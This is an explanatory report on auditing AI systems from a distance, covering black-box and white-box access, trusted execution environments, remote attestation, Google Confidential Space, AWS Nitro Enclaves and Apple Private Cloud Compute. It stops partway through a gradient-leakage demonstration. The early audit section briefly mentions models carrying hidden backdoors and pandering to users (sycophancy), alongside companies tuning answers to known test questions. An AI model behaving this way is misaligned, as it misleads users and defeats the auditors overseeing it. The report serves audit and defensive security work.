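# Auditing AI systems without administrative access to production

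## Why auditors need to look inside, and how software can be checked from a distance

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, usually by people outside the company that built it, to identify the system's risks and check the company's claims about it. Some audits examine the model itself, which consists of weights, the numbers that training produces. Others examine the software around the model, which receives a user's message, passes it to the model, filters the answer, and then deletes or keeps the record. Both kinds of audit require material that companies rarely publish.

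The most direct way for auditors to look inside an AI system is to log in to the machines that serve real users, known as the production environment. But anyone with such a login, including someone who steals the password, can read what users have typed and alter the software under examination. Engineers have therefore tried to separate inspection from production. Auditors open, run and modify a copy of the system in an inspection environment, which holds no real users' data, and they have no administrative access to the live service. Because they have examined only a copy, they also need some reason to believe that the same software is running in production.

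### What an auditor misses by only asking questions

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three main kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs to the system and studies the outputs, much as a customer could. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer, and train the model further (fine-tuning). Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, such as source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the results of the company's own tests. There are also many degrees of grey-box access, in which the auditor sees a few internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word.

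An auditor with black-box access can try only some of the practically unlimited inputs a model accepts, so queries can prove that a fault exists but not that there are none. The auditor may never find a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. The auditor also cannot test the system's components separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, an outsider cannot tell whether the model refused or a separate filter caught the message, and the difference is important if someone later steals the model without the filter. A company that knows the test questions can also tune the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

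Casper and colleagues illustrate the gap with sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to pander to its user. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model gives different answers to conservatives and liberals. With queries alone, she can collect examples and look for a pattern. With white-box access, she can also test whether a classifier can distinguish the two kinds of user from the model's internal values. If it cannot, she has stronger evidence that the model will not pander in this way than any number of even-handed answers would give her, though they acknowledge that the methods are imperfect. Fine-tuning lets an auditor test whether a harmful ability has been removed or only suppressed, because a little further training on a small number of examples can restore abilities that a company has trained a model to withhold.

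In practice, outsiders have mostly had less access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) reported in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that companies often restricted external evaluators to black-box access and gave them days rather than weeks. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

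Companies have reason for caution, because an evaluator with deep access could leak the weights, and even grey-box access can reveal trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator can work out details of a model's size and architecture from the word probabilities it returns. Casper and colleagues propose several remedies. An interface could let auditors run white-box analyses while the weights stay on the company's servers. Auditors could work in a secure room on the company's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors do at nuclear sites. Contracts could add penalties for leaks. These measures protect the company's secrets, but a live service also holds its users' secrets.

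To check promises about users' data, auditors need outside-the-box access. For example, a provider that promises zero data retention says it keeps no copy of a request after answering it. Auditors can't test that promise by querying the system, because the answer looks the same whether or not the server kept a copy. They have to read the code, and then someone has to establish that the servers run that code.

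### What an administrator can do

Giving an auditor an administrator's login would be the simplest way to let her inspect a production system, but it could put users' data at risk. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which describes the system the company built to handle AI requests from its devices, explains what such a login ordinarily allows. Staff who run a cloud AI service monitor it constantly, and during an outage they can generally use highly privileged emergency access, known as "break-glass" access. This might be a remote shell, which gives them a command line on a distant machine. A company can set careful rules about who may open such a session, but Apple's engineers consider it exceptionally difficult to limit what the person does once it is open. An administrator backing up a failing server may copy users' data by accident. Ransomware gangs try to steal administrators' credentials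 because these credentials give such broad access.

The machines that run an AI service often belong to a cloud provider, which has its own administrators. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, states that the provider can read the memory of its customers' virtual machines (software computers, several of which may share one physical machine) without any restriction. Encrypting the disks and the network does not prevent this, because an ordinary processor keeps data unencrypted in memory while working on it. A malicious administrator of the physical machine can also modify a customer's program before it starts, or write to its memory while it runs.

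The usual safeguard is a policy that forbids misuse and an audit log of what administrators do. NIST, the US standards institute, warns in its catalogue of security controls that people with privileged access who are being audited may inhibit the auditing or modify the records. To counter this, an organisation can use measures listed in the catalogue, such as writing logs to media that nobody can overwrite, keeping them on a physically separate system, requiring two people to approve a deletion, or letting only a small group control the logging.

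These measures are worth having, but they mostly protect a record that already exists. NIST notes that write-once storage does not protect a record while the system is generating it, before it reaches storage. Someone who can change the running software can disable the code that would have produced the entry. Even a perfect log only documents a breach of users' privacy after it has happened. Administrators also remain able to do things that policy forbids.

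An auditor with the same login brings the same risks. Her credentials are one more set for criminals to steal. Her access also weakens her evidence, because nobody can afterwards rule out that she changed the system, deliberately or not. Her findings go out of date quickly. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that audits of the most capable AI systems need "deep, secure access to non-public information", but they also warn that a conclusion that was accurate at the time may mislead within days or weeks, as the company changes its models and the software around them.

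### Hashes, sealed machines and signed reports

The alternative is to let the auditor inspect a copy of the system at leisure and have the live machine produce evidence of what it is running. The techniques come from ordinary computer security, and most predate the current wave of AI.

The basic tool for checking software from a distance is the cryptographic hash. A hash function takes a file of any size and returns a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. If the function is sound, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. When a machine hashes the software it loads, engineers call the result a measurement.

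Measuring usually happens in stages, so that no program has to measure itself. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the standard vocabulary and gives the example of a device that starts from code in read-only memory. That code measures the bootloader before handing over control, and the bootloader then measures the core of the operating system. A tampered operating system cannot hide its hash, because an earlier stage has already recorded it.

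A measurement at start-up covers only the machine's initial state, as Imamura (2026) points out in *Attestable Audit*. Something also has to measure any files the machine opens later. Linux has a component that can log the hash of each file as programs access it. This matters for AI systems because a server may load many gigabytes of weights as a separate file after it has started. Unless some part of the system measures that file, the evidence covers the program but not the model.

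Measuring a program is of little use if an administrator can alter it a second later. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent this. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, defines a TEE as an environment that offers some level of assurance that unauthorised parties cannot view or alter the data in use inside it, or alter the code. The consortium says these parties may include system administrators, the service provider and the owner of the hardware.

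According to ANSSI, a TEE keeps protected data in memory only in encrypted form, under a key that no software on the machine can read, however privileged. The processor decrypts the data on the way in, works on it in isolation, and encrypts the result on the way out, so an administrator who copies the memory gets unreadable data. Older TEEs, such as Intel's SGX, protect part of a single program, which developers have to restructure for the purpose. Newer ones from AMD and Intel protect a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine, and run existing applications unmodified.

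A TEE removes the host's operating system and administrators from the trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a guarantee to hold. The processor, its low-level software and everything inside the TEE remain part of that base. The TEE protects whatever program runs inside it, even one that contains a remote shell or writes users' messages to an outside disk.

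The hardware also has limits. The consortium aims to make attacks no longer "economically or logically viable", and excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its goals. ANSSI considers the technology a useful extra layer of protection, but not secure enough against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks. It advises anyone worried about such attacks to avoid shared machines run by providers they cannot trust.

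A user on the other side of the world cannot see whether a server has a TEE at all. Remote attestation addresses this. The hardware produces a report with the measurement of the loaded software and details of the processor, and signs it with a key that the chip protects. Birkholz and colleagues name the parties involved:

- The attester is the machine that produces the evidence.
- The verifier is whoever checks the evidence. The relying party acts on the result, as when a phone decides whether to send a message. One device can do both jobs.
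- The endorser, typically the hardware maker, vouches for the machine's ability to measure and sign honestly.
- The reference value provider, typically the maker of the software, supplies the measurements that the verifier should expect.

The chain ends in a root of trust, here the hardware key and its maker, which the verifier has to accept on the maker's word alone.

An operator could mislead a verifier with a genuine report, so attestation needs a few safeguards. The operator could replay an old report, so the verifier normally sends a fresh random number that the new report must include. The operator could also show a report from one machine and route the user's data to another. To prevent this, the report can include an encryption key that belongs to the attested machine, and the user's device then encrypts its messages with that key. The report should also show whether the program is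 running in debug mode, which lets a developer look inside it as it runs.

The verifier compares the measurement with an expected value, called the reference value, and what a match proves depends on where that value comes from. As Imamura explains, a verifier who can obtain the program, or build it from public source code, can compute the reference value independently. If the program is secret, the verifier has to accept the supplier's value, and a match then shows only that "something with this digest is running inside the TEE". If the supplier also operates the server, both numbers come from the same company.

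Computing the reference value from source code takes some preparation. *Definitions*, from the Reproducible Builds project, calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-for-bit identical copies. Ordinary builds often fail this test because the tools may insert the date and time, the folder name or the local language settings, or process files in a varying order. Two untampered builds of the same source then have different hashes. Developers have to remove these variations one at a time. Until they do, an auditor who has read all the source code can still compute a hash that doesn't match production, even when production was built from that same code.

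The last tool is a transparency log, a public list that only permits additions, where reference values can be published so that everyone sees the same ones. *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025), from the security firm Trail of Bits, explains that an ordinary database is not enough because insiders or intruders can tamper with it, so users would only have moved their trust from the software to the database. A transparency log stores its entries in a Merkle tree, which combines the entries' hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one hash represents the entire log. Altering or deleting an old entry would change that top hash, and independent parties called witnesses watch for such changes.

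Logging a release doesn't make it trustworthy. Someone who has stolen a developer's signing identity can log a malicious release, and the log will preserve it as securely as a good one. The thief can't hide the entry afterwards, but Trail of Bits stresses that most of the benefit is lost if nobody watches for unexpected entries.

### One changed line

Suppose a company runs a chatbot on confidential virtual machines and promises to keep no copies of users' messages. It publishes the source code of version 12 of its server software. An auditor reads the code, finds the setting `save_requests = false`, traces it through the program and concludes that the server discards each message after answering. She then follows the published build instructions and hashes the result, which gives `4f9a27` (real hashes are much longer).

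She looks up version 12 in the transparency log, finds `4f9a27` and checks that the entry belongs to the log. Then she connects to a live server, as any user might, and sends it a random number. The server returns a signed report containing her random number, the measurement `4f9a27` and a statement that debug mode is off. The signature traces back to the chip maker. Without ever logging in to the server, she now has good evidence that it started with the software she read.

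A week later, an engineer investigating a fault changes the setting to `save_requests = true`, rebuilds the software and installs it on the servers.

| Source of the hash | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor's own build | `4f9a27` | `4f9a27` |
| Public log, version 12 | `4f9a27` | `4f9a27` |
| Live server's signed report | `4f9a27` | `b83e06` |

The check now fails. If the chatbot's app makes the same comparison before sending anything, it will not connect. The same would happen if the engineer had only corrected a spelling mistake, because the comparison detects a difference but cannot show whether it is harmful.

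The company cannot get round the check by having the altered server report `4f9a27`, because the hardware takes the measurement and holds the signing key. It could instead add `b83e06` to the log as version 13. An app that accepts any logged version would then connect to the altered server, and users would be exposed until somebody noticed. But the entry is public and permanent, so an auditor who monitors the log would see a release she has not examined and could ask for its source.

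A dishonest operator could also keep one unaltered server for the auditor and send everyone else to altered ones. This works if only the auditor checks, which is a strong reason to build the check into every user's app and run it on every connection. If the auditor misread the code and missed a flaw, the hashes will all still match and the flaw will remain in the running software.

### Three questions to ask of any arrangement

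Real systems have more parts than this one, and companies combine the tools in different ways or leave some out. Asking the same three questions about each arrangement makes them comparable.

A company may allow inspection of its full source code, the finished program without its source, the build process, the weights, or only documents it has selected. It also matters whether anyone may inspect them or only a firm the company has hired.

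The operator's and cloud provider's administrators can change production, as can anyone who can approve a software update and anyone who steals the credentials of any of these people.

Systems differ in who can verify that the two match. In some, every user's device can check on each connection. In others, an auditor could check on the day of her visit, and in still others nobody outside the company can check.

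A company can have a good answer to one of these questions without having good answers to the others. For example, it can publish all its source code and still keep a remote shell on its servers, or it can lock its own staff out of machines whose software no outsider has read.

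## Google Confidential Space and AWS Nitro Enclaves: one image to inspect, another to run

Google and AWS sell ready-made ways to separate inspection from production. A customer can run a program in debug mode or in a production mode that shuts developers out, and the attestation shows which mode is in use. The secret inside may be personal data or an AI model. In Google's tutorial *Securing ML models and Intellectual Property using Confidential Space*, for example, one company owns a model and a second company, which the owner does not trust, runs it.

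### Two operating systems, or one file with a switch

Google's Confidential Space runs on a confidential virtual machine. Google supplies the operating system, and the customer supplies a container, which packages a program with the files it needs. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space images* describes two variants of the operating system. The debug image accepts remote logins over SSH and gives the operator root access, meaning full control of the virtual machine. It also keeps the machine running after the program finishes so that developers can inspect it. Google intends this image only for testing on non-production data. The production image disables remote access.

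An AWS Nitro enclave is an isolated environment that a customer starts from an ordinary AWS virtual machine, known as the parent instance. Unlike with Google Confidential Space, the customer builds a single image file, containing the operating system's core and the application, and chooses the mode when starting the enclave. Adding `--debug-mode` or `--attach-console` to the start command opens the enclave's console to the developer.

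An auditor of a Nitro enclave can therefore debug the exact file that will later run in production. In Confidential Space, she can debug the same container, but on a different operating system image from the one used in production.

### How the attestation reveals the mode

NCC Group, a security firm, has assessed Confidential Space twice for Google. In the first assessment, Gazdag, Brooks and Chlopecki (2022), in *Confidential Space Security Review*, describe how a machine proves what it is running:

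1. As the machine starts, it measures the core of the operating system, the read-only file system and the start-up settings. One of these settings lists the services that must stay off.
2. A Google program called the launcher fetches the container and measures its hash and settings.
3. The machine signs the measurements, together with a fresh random number, and sends them to Google's attestation service.
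4. The service compares them with expected values in a database that Google manages. If they match, it issues a signed token that is valid for one hour.

The token contains its results as readable claims. According to Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims*, the value of `dbgstat` is `disabled-since-boot` for a production image and `enabled` for a debug image. The `swname` claim can't be used to identify the production image, because its value is `CONFIDENTIAL_SPACE` for both.

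Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions*, the guide to writing rules about these claims, gives the debug value of `dbgstat` as `enable` instead of `enabled`. A rule that only rejects the debug value could let a debug machine through if it uses the wrong spelling, but requiring the production value avoids this problem. Intel also uses the name `dbgstat` in its general token format, but there it shows whether the hardware's own debugging facilities are on.

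Confidential Space has supported one NVIDIA H100 graphics processor per machine since April 2026, and AI workloads that use one have another setting to check. The processor's driver has its own developer mode, `DEVTOOLS`, which turns off the security protections. The driver's mode appears in a separate claim in the token, so a rule about the operating system's debug status doesn't cover it.

On AWS, the Nitro Hypervisor, which runs the virtual machines, produces the signed report. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* lists six measurements, called PCRs. PCR0 is a hash of the image file, PCR1 covers the operating system's core, and PCR2 covers the application. The build tool prints these three when it creates the file. The other three identify the parent instance, its assigned role and the certificate that signed the image.

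If the enclave is started in debug mode, the measurements in the report are all zeros, so the report can't show which program is running. To connect her debugging session to production, an auditor has to instead use the hash that the build tool printed for the file she debugged.

### Refusing the key to a debug machine

Attestation doesn't stop an operator from starting a debug machine. To keep real data out of such a machine, the data owner encrypts the data and has a key service decrypt it only for machines whose attestation satisfies a rule.

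AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* gives an example rule that allows decryption only if PCR0 matches a stated value. The key service denies any request without a valid attestation document, and it records the value in the customer's activity log. A debug enclave fails the test because its PCR0 is zero.

An administrator can, however, write a rule that accepts the all-zero measurements of a debug enclave. Anjuna's *Updating the KMS policy to authorize AWS Nitro Enclaves*, a software vendor's guide, tells customers to test the connection to the key service with a debug enclave first, but warns them never to let such enclaves reach production secrets. Prowler, a tool that scans cloud accounts for security problems, flags every key that a debug enclave has called within a set period, 90 days by default. This check is sensible because development images have turned up in live AI services.

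Google recommends a rule that requires the operating system's support status to be `STABLE`. Production images have this status while Google supports and monitors them, which lasts about six months. Debug images have no support status, so the rule excludes them, along with experimental images. An old image can currently keep the `STABLE` status after its six months, but from April 2027 Google will remove that status.

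### A worked example

Suppose a hospital wants to use a company's AI model to summarise patients' letters. The company wrote the program and will operate the machine it runs on. The hospital owns the letters and hires an auditor.

The company gives the auditor its source code and the finished container, whose hash is `71c0de` (shortened here). She reads the code and checks that the container matches it. Rebuilding the container from the source may produce a different hash. For instance, the sample build file in Google Cloud's *Create your first Confidential Space environment* fetches the latest versions of its base components at the time of the build. Unless the build is reproducible, she has to examine the finished container itself.

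She then starts the container on the debug image, with invented letters encrypted under a test key. Logged in as root, she can watch which files the program writes and which network addresses it contacts. She can also feed it malformed letters to see whether an error message exposes their text.

When she is satisfied, the hospital encrypts the real letters under a second key. Its rule requires a `STABLE` Confidential Space image, the container hash `71c0de`, and the graphics processor's protections switched on. The operator must also not have changed the container's start-up command or environment variables (settings passed to a program when it starts). The company then starts a production machine.

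| What the company starts | Operating system | Container hash | Settings changed | Real key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The audited container, with login enabled | Debug | `71c0de` | No | Refused |
| A modified container | Production | `e95b12` | No | Refused |
| The audited container, with extra logging switched on | Production | `71c0de` | Yes | Refused |
| The audited container | Production | `71c0de` | No | Released |

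The third row shows that the hash is not enough, because a setting could make the approved container write patients' letters to a log. The company can decide which settings an operator may change, and the hospital's own rule gives the hospital a second check that doesn't depend on the company.

The two keys also need to stay separate. Google's tutorial, in which two people compare salaries without revealing them, suggests removing the `STABLE` condition from the existing rule and starting the debug image to debug. That rule still controls access to the same keys, so while the condition is missing, the operator can run the approved container on a machine where he has root access, and the key service will decrypt the real salaries there.

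### What NCC Group tested

The 2022 assessment took three consultants 68 person-days. They reviewed the design, the hardening of the virtual machine and container, the open-source program that requests attestations, and Google's attestation service, which they tested from outside without its source code. Gazdag and colleagues reported no vulnerabilities in the components they examined. They excluded attacks with physical access to the processor, attacks in which the workload's author takes part, and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from effects such as timing.

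The second assessment came after Google added Intel's confidential-computing technology, TDX, and Intel Trust Authority, a service that can verify attestations in place of Google's own. *Confidential Space Security Assessment* (Pey, Gazdag and Costa, 2025) covers 34 person-days of work by three consultants between 5 May and 2 June 2025. The consultants tested how machines interact with both attestation services, reviewed the virtual machine's configuration, read and tested the launcher, and wrote a threat model. Intel TDX itself was out of scope.

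They reported twelve findings, seven of low severity and five informational. Two further entries were false positives. Most of the low-severity findings concern what an attacker could do after getting into the machine. For example, most processes ran as root, and a Linux security feature that confines programs was switched on but had no rules to enforce.

A more serious risk in the threat model arises when a data owner's access rule on AWS omits the check for `STABLE`. An operator can then run the approved workload on a debug image, log in and take the attestation token. Pey and colleagues state that no existing control mitigates this threat. Google had documented the `STABLE` claim, but Pey and colleagues thought some readers might not appreciate its importance, and recommended that access rules explicitly require it.

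Because NCC Group's reviewers couldn't log in to a production machine, they wrote containers that sent the machine's token out or opened a reverse shell, a connection from inside the machine that accepts commands from outside. They then used the token on a computer outside Google's cloud to obtain valid access credentials. In the setup from Google's tutorial, those credentials could give access to an account with permission to decrypt users' data. NCC Group rated the finding informational and recommended that Google tie each token to the machine that received it.

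That test also shows a limit of the production image, which blocks logins from outside but does not prevent the container from opening its own shell. The data owner is protected only if someone has inspected the container and the rule specifies its hash.

### Is the difference only the debugging tools?

An auditor who has explored the debug image needs a reason to believe that the production image behaves the same way apart from the missing login. Nitro Enclaves largely avoids this problem because the file is identical in debug and production modes. The auditor still has to trust AWS's hypervisor, which controls the mode and signs the report.

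For Confidential Space, the best evidence comes from the build scripts that Pey and colleagues read. Both images start from the same file system, and a script then customises each one. For production, the script adds thirteen named components, including the SSH server, to the list of services that must stay off. The machine measures that list as part of its start-up settings, so nobody can shorten it before start-up without changing the measurement.

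The similarity between the debug and production images helps an auditor, but it also leaves unnecessary tools in production. The production image still contains the SSH files, Python and several programs for transferring data. An attacker who had broken out of the container could switch the SSH server back on with two commands without changing the start-up measurements. NCC Group recommended removing these files, which would make the production image safer. But if Google left them in the debug image, the two images would have less in common.

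The consultants faced the same difficulty as any other auditor. Several of the command outputs in their report come from a debug machine. For instance, the list of processes running as root includes the SSH server and two management programs that the production script disables. The consultants separately reviewed the production image's service files and found no active services of concern except some login prompts, which nobody could use because the accounts had no passwords.

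A comparison of the two images also goes out of date. In November 2023 the developer yawangwang, in *Enable memory monitoring in CS*, re-enabled one of the disabled services in the production image to collect data on memory use. An auditor could have read this change because it was public. But Google Cloud's *Confidential Space release notes* list at least one new image in every month from December 2025 to June 2026, and a rule that requires `STABLE` accepts each of them without a new inspection. A data owner can instead require a specific version number, but must then update the rule for every security fix.

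A version number is also weaker evidence than a hash. Google's token contains the container's hash, which an auditor can compare with the container she inspected. For the operating system, the token gives only a version number, a debug status and a support status, all of which depend on Google's database of expected values. Neither NCC Group's reports nor Google's guides to the images and claims describe a way for an outsider to rebuild the production image and calculate its measurements.

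Intel's attestation service solves only part of this. It can independently check that a machine matches Google's reference values, but the data owner still depends on Google for what those values represent. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced the service's general availability for Confidential Space and presented it as a way to separate verification from the cloud provider. Pey and colleagues went further, writing that combining Intel's service with storage on AWS "eliminates the need to place implicit trust in Google". In their own threat model, however, Intel's service downloads its reference values from Google, which also signs them. They warn that an insider or a state that tampered with Google's store of these values could get altered firmware accepted, and they recommend requiring several people to approve any change to it.

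## Apple Private Cloud Compute: published software and no remote shell

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles AI requests that are too demanding for the models on an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple publishes all the software that runs on a PCC server, including the operating system, whereas Confidential Space gives an auditor no hash for its operating system. Each user's device checks the server's measurements before sending it any data.

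Users have little say in whether they rely on PCC. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) studied the compiled programs to learn how Apple's devices use the service. They found that a Mac proofreads text locally but sends it to PCC for a summary. The Mac doesn't notify the user, and no setting keeps requests on the device.

### Five requirements

A large model cannot work on text it cannot read, so a PCC server has to decrypt each request. That rules out the end-to-end encryption that protects iMessage. Apple instead set five requirements for the servers:

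- Stateless computation: the server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards, even in logs.
- Enforceable guarantees: technical controls enforce the promises, which must not depend on outside components such as load balancers (the machines that distribute requests among servers).
- No privileged runtime access: Apple's staff have no interface that would let them bypass the protections, even during an outage.
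- Non-targetability: an attacker cannot go after one person's data without a broad attack on the whole system, which someone would probably notice.
- Verifiable transparency: outside researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the production servers run the same software.

The first requirement has become harder to audit as PCC has taken on more kinds of work. In July 2026, ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' published documents, captured the contents list of Apple's PCC security guide. The list includes a component for longer conversations that keeps "bounded cross-request state". An auditor now has to find out how long that state lasts and what can read it, as well as whether the server deletes each request when it finishes.

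### What is left for an administrator to use

A PCC server, which Apple calls a node, runs a cut-down and hardened version of the software underlying iOS and macOS. Apple left out the remote shell and the interactive debugging tools that data-centre administrators normally use, and nobody can switch a node into Developer Mode. Unlike Confidential Space's production image, a node therefore has no dormant SSH server for an intruder to restart.

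To keep an intruder from running their own shell, a node runs only code on a list that Apple has signed and approved for that node. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor inside Apple's chips, loads the list, and nobody can add to it while the node is running.

Apple's engineers still need to know when a node is failing. On an ordinary server, programs can write any text to a log, so a user's message can easily end up in an error report. PCC has no general-purpose logging. Only logs and metrics that Apple specified in advance can leave a node, and a program called `splunkloggingd` filters them. Any personal data that reaches the node's disk becomes unreadable at the next restart, because the Secure Enclave then creates new encryption keys and does not keep the old ones.

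The nodes have some diagnostic functions. The guide's contents list mentions "privacy-aware management, observation, and debug capabilities", and the guide has a chapter on settings that operators can change while a node is running. An auditor should look closely at those settings because a program's hash does not cover them.

These measures take power away from individual administrators and leave it with the people who approve releases. Apple could still sign a new version of PCC that contains a remote shell. The requirement for verifiable transparency is meant to stop it from doing so secretly.

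### How a phone checks a server

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a long email. The descriptions by Apple and by Dittmar and colleagues give roughly this sequence:

1. The phone already holds tokens showing that it is entitled to use PCC. Apple's servers sign them with a technique called blind signatures, which prevents the servers from recognising a token when the phone later spends it.
2. The phone asks for available nodes, and a load balancer suggests a few that are likely to be free. The load balancer has no information about who the user is.
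3. The phone obtains each node's attestation, which contains the measurements of its software. It checks the node's certificate and looks for a release with the same measurements in the public transparency log.
4. The phone encrypts the email, then encrypts the key to it separately for each node that passed. A node that failed the check cannot open the message.
5. The request travels through a relay run by another company. The relay can see the phone's internet address but not the email, and it hides the address from Apple.
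6. A node decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the data.

Because every phone makes this comparison, Apple could not keep one honest server just for auditors. An attacker who captured a single node would gain little, because each phone encrypts its request for only a few nodes and the load balancer cannot steer a chosen person's requests to the captured one.

Some requests need several nodes. According to the guide's contents list, a node can then check other nodes' attestations on the phone's behalf. That part of the comparison happens on the server, so auditors need to inspect the code that performs it too.

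### What the 90-day rule costs

The log contains measurements of the software images, and Apple publishes the images separately. Apple originally promised to release every production image within 90 days of its entry in the log, or once the relevant software updates were available, whichever came first. *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) reports that Apple's current guide allows the delay only for some releases, in specified circumstances.

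The reason is probably security. PCC shares its foundations with iOS, so attackers could use an image that fixes a flaw to find the same flaw on iPhones that do not yet have the fix.

If Apple logs a release on 1 March, phones can accept it immediately. An auditor sees the new entry the same day, but she cannot tell from a hash what has changed. In the worst case, she gets the image on 30 May. If the release contains a fault, people may have been sending their emails to the faulty software for three months before any outsider could notice. If Apple replaced the release in April, she is examining software that no longer runs anywhere.

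She eventually gets her evidence, because the log entry is permanent and a cleaner image would not match it. The rule therefore works better as a deterrent than as protection for people using the service in the meantime. It also relies on Apple to publish the image as promised, since a phone can check only that the release is in the log. If Apple missed the deadline, researchers would see an entry with no image and could complain.

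Phones could instead refuse any release until its image had been public for a week or two. That would give auditors time to inspect it before phones accepted it, but it would also delay urgent security fixes.

### A copy of the server on a Mac

On 24 October 2024 Apple released the Virtual Research Environment (VRE), which runs PCC's software in a virtual machine. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* says the VRE works on any Mac with Apple silicon and at least 16 GB of memory. Apple had given it to third-party auditors and selected researchers earlier.

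With the VRE, a researcher can list the releases in the log, verify the log's consistency, download the images, start one and send it requests. She can also modify the software and attach a debugger, neither of which is possible on a production node. Husain and Nguyen add that she can load her own software packages, give them any permissions and change the security settings. By July 2026 Apple's guide also listed a tool that replaces PCC applications with stand-ins she controls, to see how the rest of the system responds to arbitrary behaviour from them.

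To test the promise that nodes keep nothing, an auditor could send the virtual node an email containing an invented phrase, wait for the summary, and search the node's memory and disk for that phrase. Because the email is made up, a mistake in the test would not expose anyone's data.

The virtual copy handles requests with the same programs as a real node, but Apple adapted the start-up process and the operating system's core to run in a virtual machine. A simulated Secure Enclave replaces the physical one, and the Mac's graphics hardware does the model's calculations. The test with the invented phrase should therefore be a good guide to how the production programs behave, but it would provide much less evidence about whether the physical Secure Enclave protects its keys.

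The VRE also comes with demonstration models, so it does not give an auditor white-box access to the model that answers users. Apple offers no public interface for sending PCC arbitrary questions, so to get black-box access, Dittmar and colleagues switched off security protections on a test Mac and built their own chat program. When they used the prompting method from Apple's 2024 tests, the model scored noticeably lower on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test, than Apple had reported. They suspected that differences in configuration explained much of the gap.

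Apple has also published source code for certain components, under a licence that limits its use:

- `CloudAttestation` constructs and checks the nodes' attestations.
- `Thimble` includes the program that makes the comparison on a user's device.
- `splunkloggingd` is the log filter.
- `srd_tools` contains the VRE's own tools.

Researchers mostly have to study the remaining software as compiled programs. Apple does include the bootloader and the Secure Enclave's firmware in unencrypted form, which it had not done for any earlier platform.

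To encourage people to look, Apple added PCC to its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. In 2024 it set these maximum rewards:

| What the researcher demonstrates | Maximum reward |
|---|---|
| A remote attack that runs any code with any permissions | $1,000,000 |
| A remote attack that exposes users' request data outside PCC's protected area | $250,000 |
| The same kind of exposure by an attacker with a privileged position on the network | $150,000 |
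| Running unattested code, from a privileged position on the network | $100,000 |
| Accidental disclosure through a deployment or configuration fault | $50,000 |

### What independent researchers found

Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security firm Sentry, earned $150,000 for a flaw he found using the VRE. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that the flaw was in `darwin-init`, a program that has full control of a node while the node starts. The program downloads and unpacks other software, but it did not properly check the file names inside the packages, so a malicious package could write files where it should not.

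Selmanaj used this to redirect the node's telemetry, its operational data, to a server he controlled. Belfiore (2026), in *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple*, describes the telemetry as data linked to the AI requests the node was processing. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the public record of the flaw, describes the attacker as having a privileged position on the network and lists PCC release 5E290.3 as the fix.

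An outsider with no login to Apple's servers found a serious flaw in a copy of their software on his own computer, and Apple fixed it, which is good evidence that the arrangement can work. The published source code also helped, because it showed that a function meant to validate the packages' configuration was empty. However, the faulty program was part of Apple's authorised software, so it would have passed every phone's check.

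Dittmar and colleagues confirmed that Apple's devices use the PCC protocol and found that the model's answers did not depend on earlier requests. This is expected if nodes delete each request after answering it, but a node that secretly kept copies could give the same answers.

The researchers' tests of the tokens found several differences from what Apple had published. A device holds a long-lived token and uses it to obtain one-time tokens. According to Apple's documentation, PCC verifies that the one-time token came from the long-lived one. When the researchers mixed tokens from two different Macs, requests still went through. They could also use a one-time token between two and five times. When they overwrote the signature on a long-lived token with zeros, the node accepted it, even though the published source code contains a signature check.

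The immediate harm is small because an outsider still needs a valid one-time token, and the skipped checks mainly weaken Apple's ability to limit abuse. Separately, a value stored with the one-time tokens weakens privacy because it can link different requests to the same long-lived token. Only the node that handles a request receives everything needed to make the link. Apple thanked the researchers and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks.

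The missing signature check should worry an auditor more than its direct effect suggests, because someone who read only the source code would have concluded that nodes verify the signature. The researchers thought the check existed but was not active, possibly because of a setting. Their experiment could not establish the cause.

### Two programs that return the same picture

Even a perfectly matched measurement does not show what the approved program does with the data. Husain and Nguyen demonstrated this with photographs. In September 2026 Apple announced Apple Reference Image, which uses PCC to turn raw data from an iPhone's camera into an authenticated picture. PCC needs access to the unencrypted image to do this, so Husain and Nguyen asked whether it could also learn from the image without the user knowing.

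The experimenters built two small servers to imitate the relevant parts of PCC. Both servers processed 27 photographs and returned identical files. Both also passed the attestation check, because the experimenters had put both programs in the log. But the second server also ran one training step on a 64-by-64-pixel version of each photograph and stored part of the gradient, the set of numbers used to adjust a network during training.

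Those numbers were enough to recover the small picture. For a neuron in the first layer of their network, the gradient of the weights equals the gradient of the bias (a constant that the neuron adds) multiplied by the input:

∇W = ∇b · x

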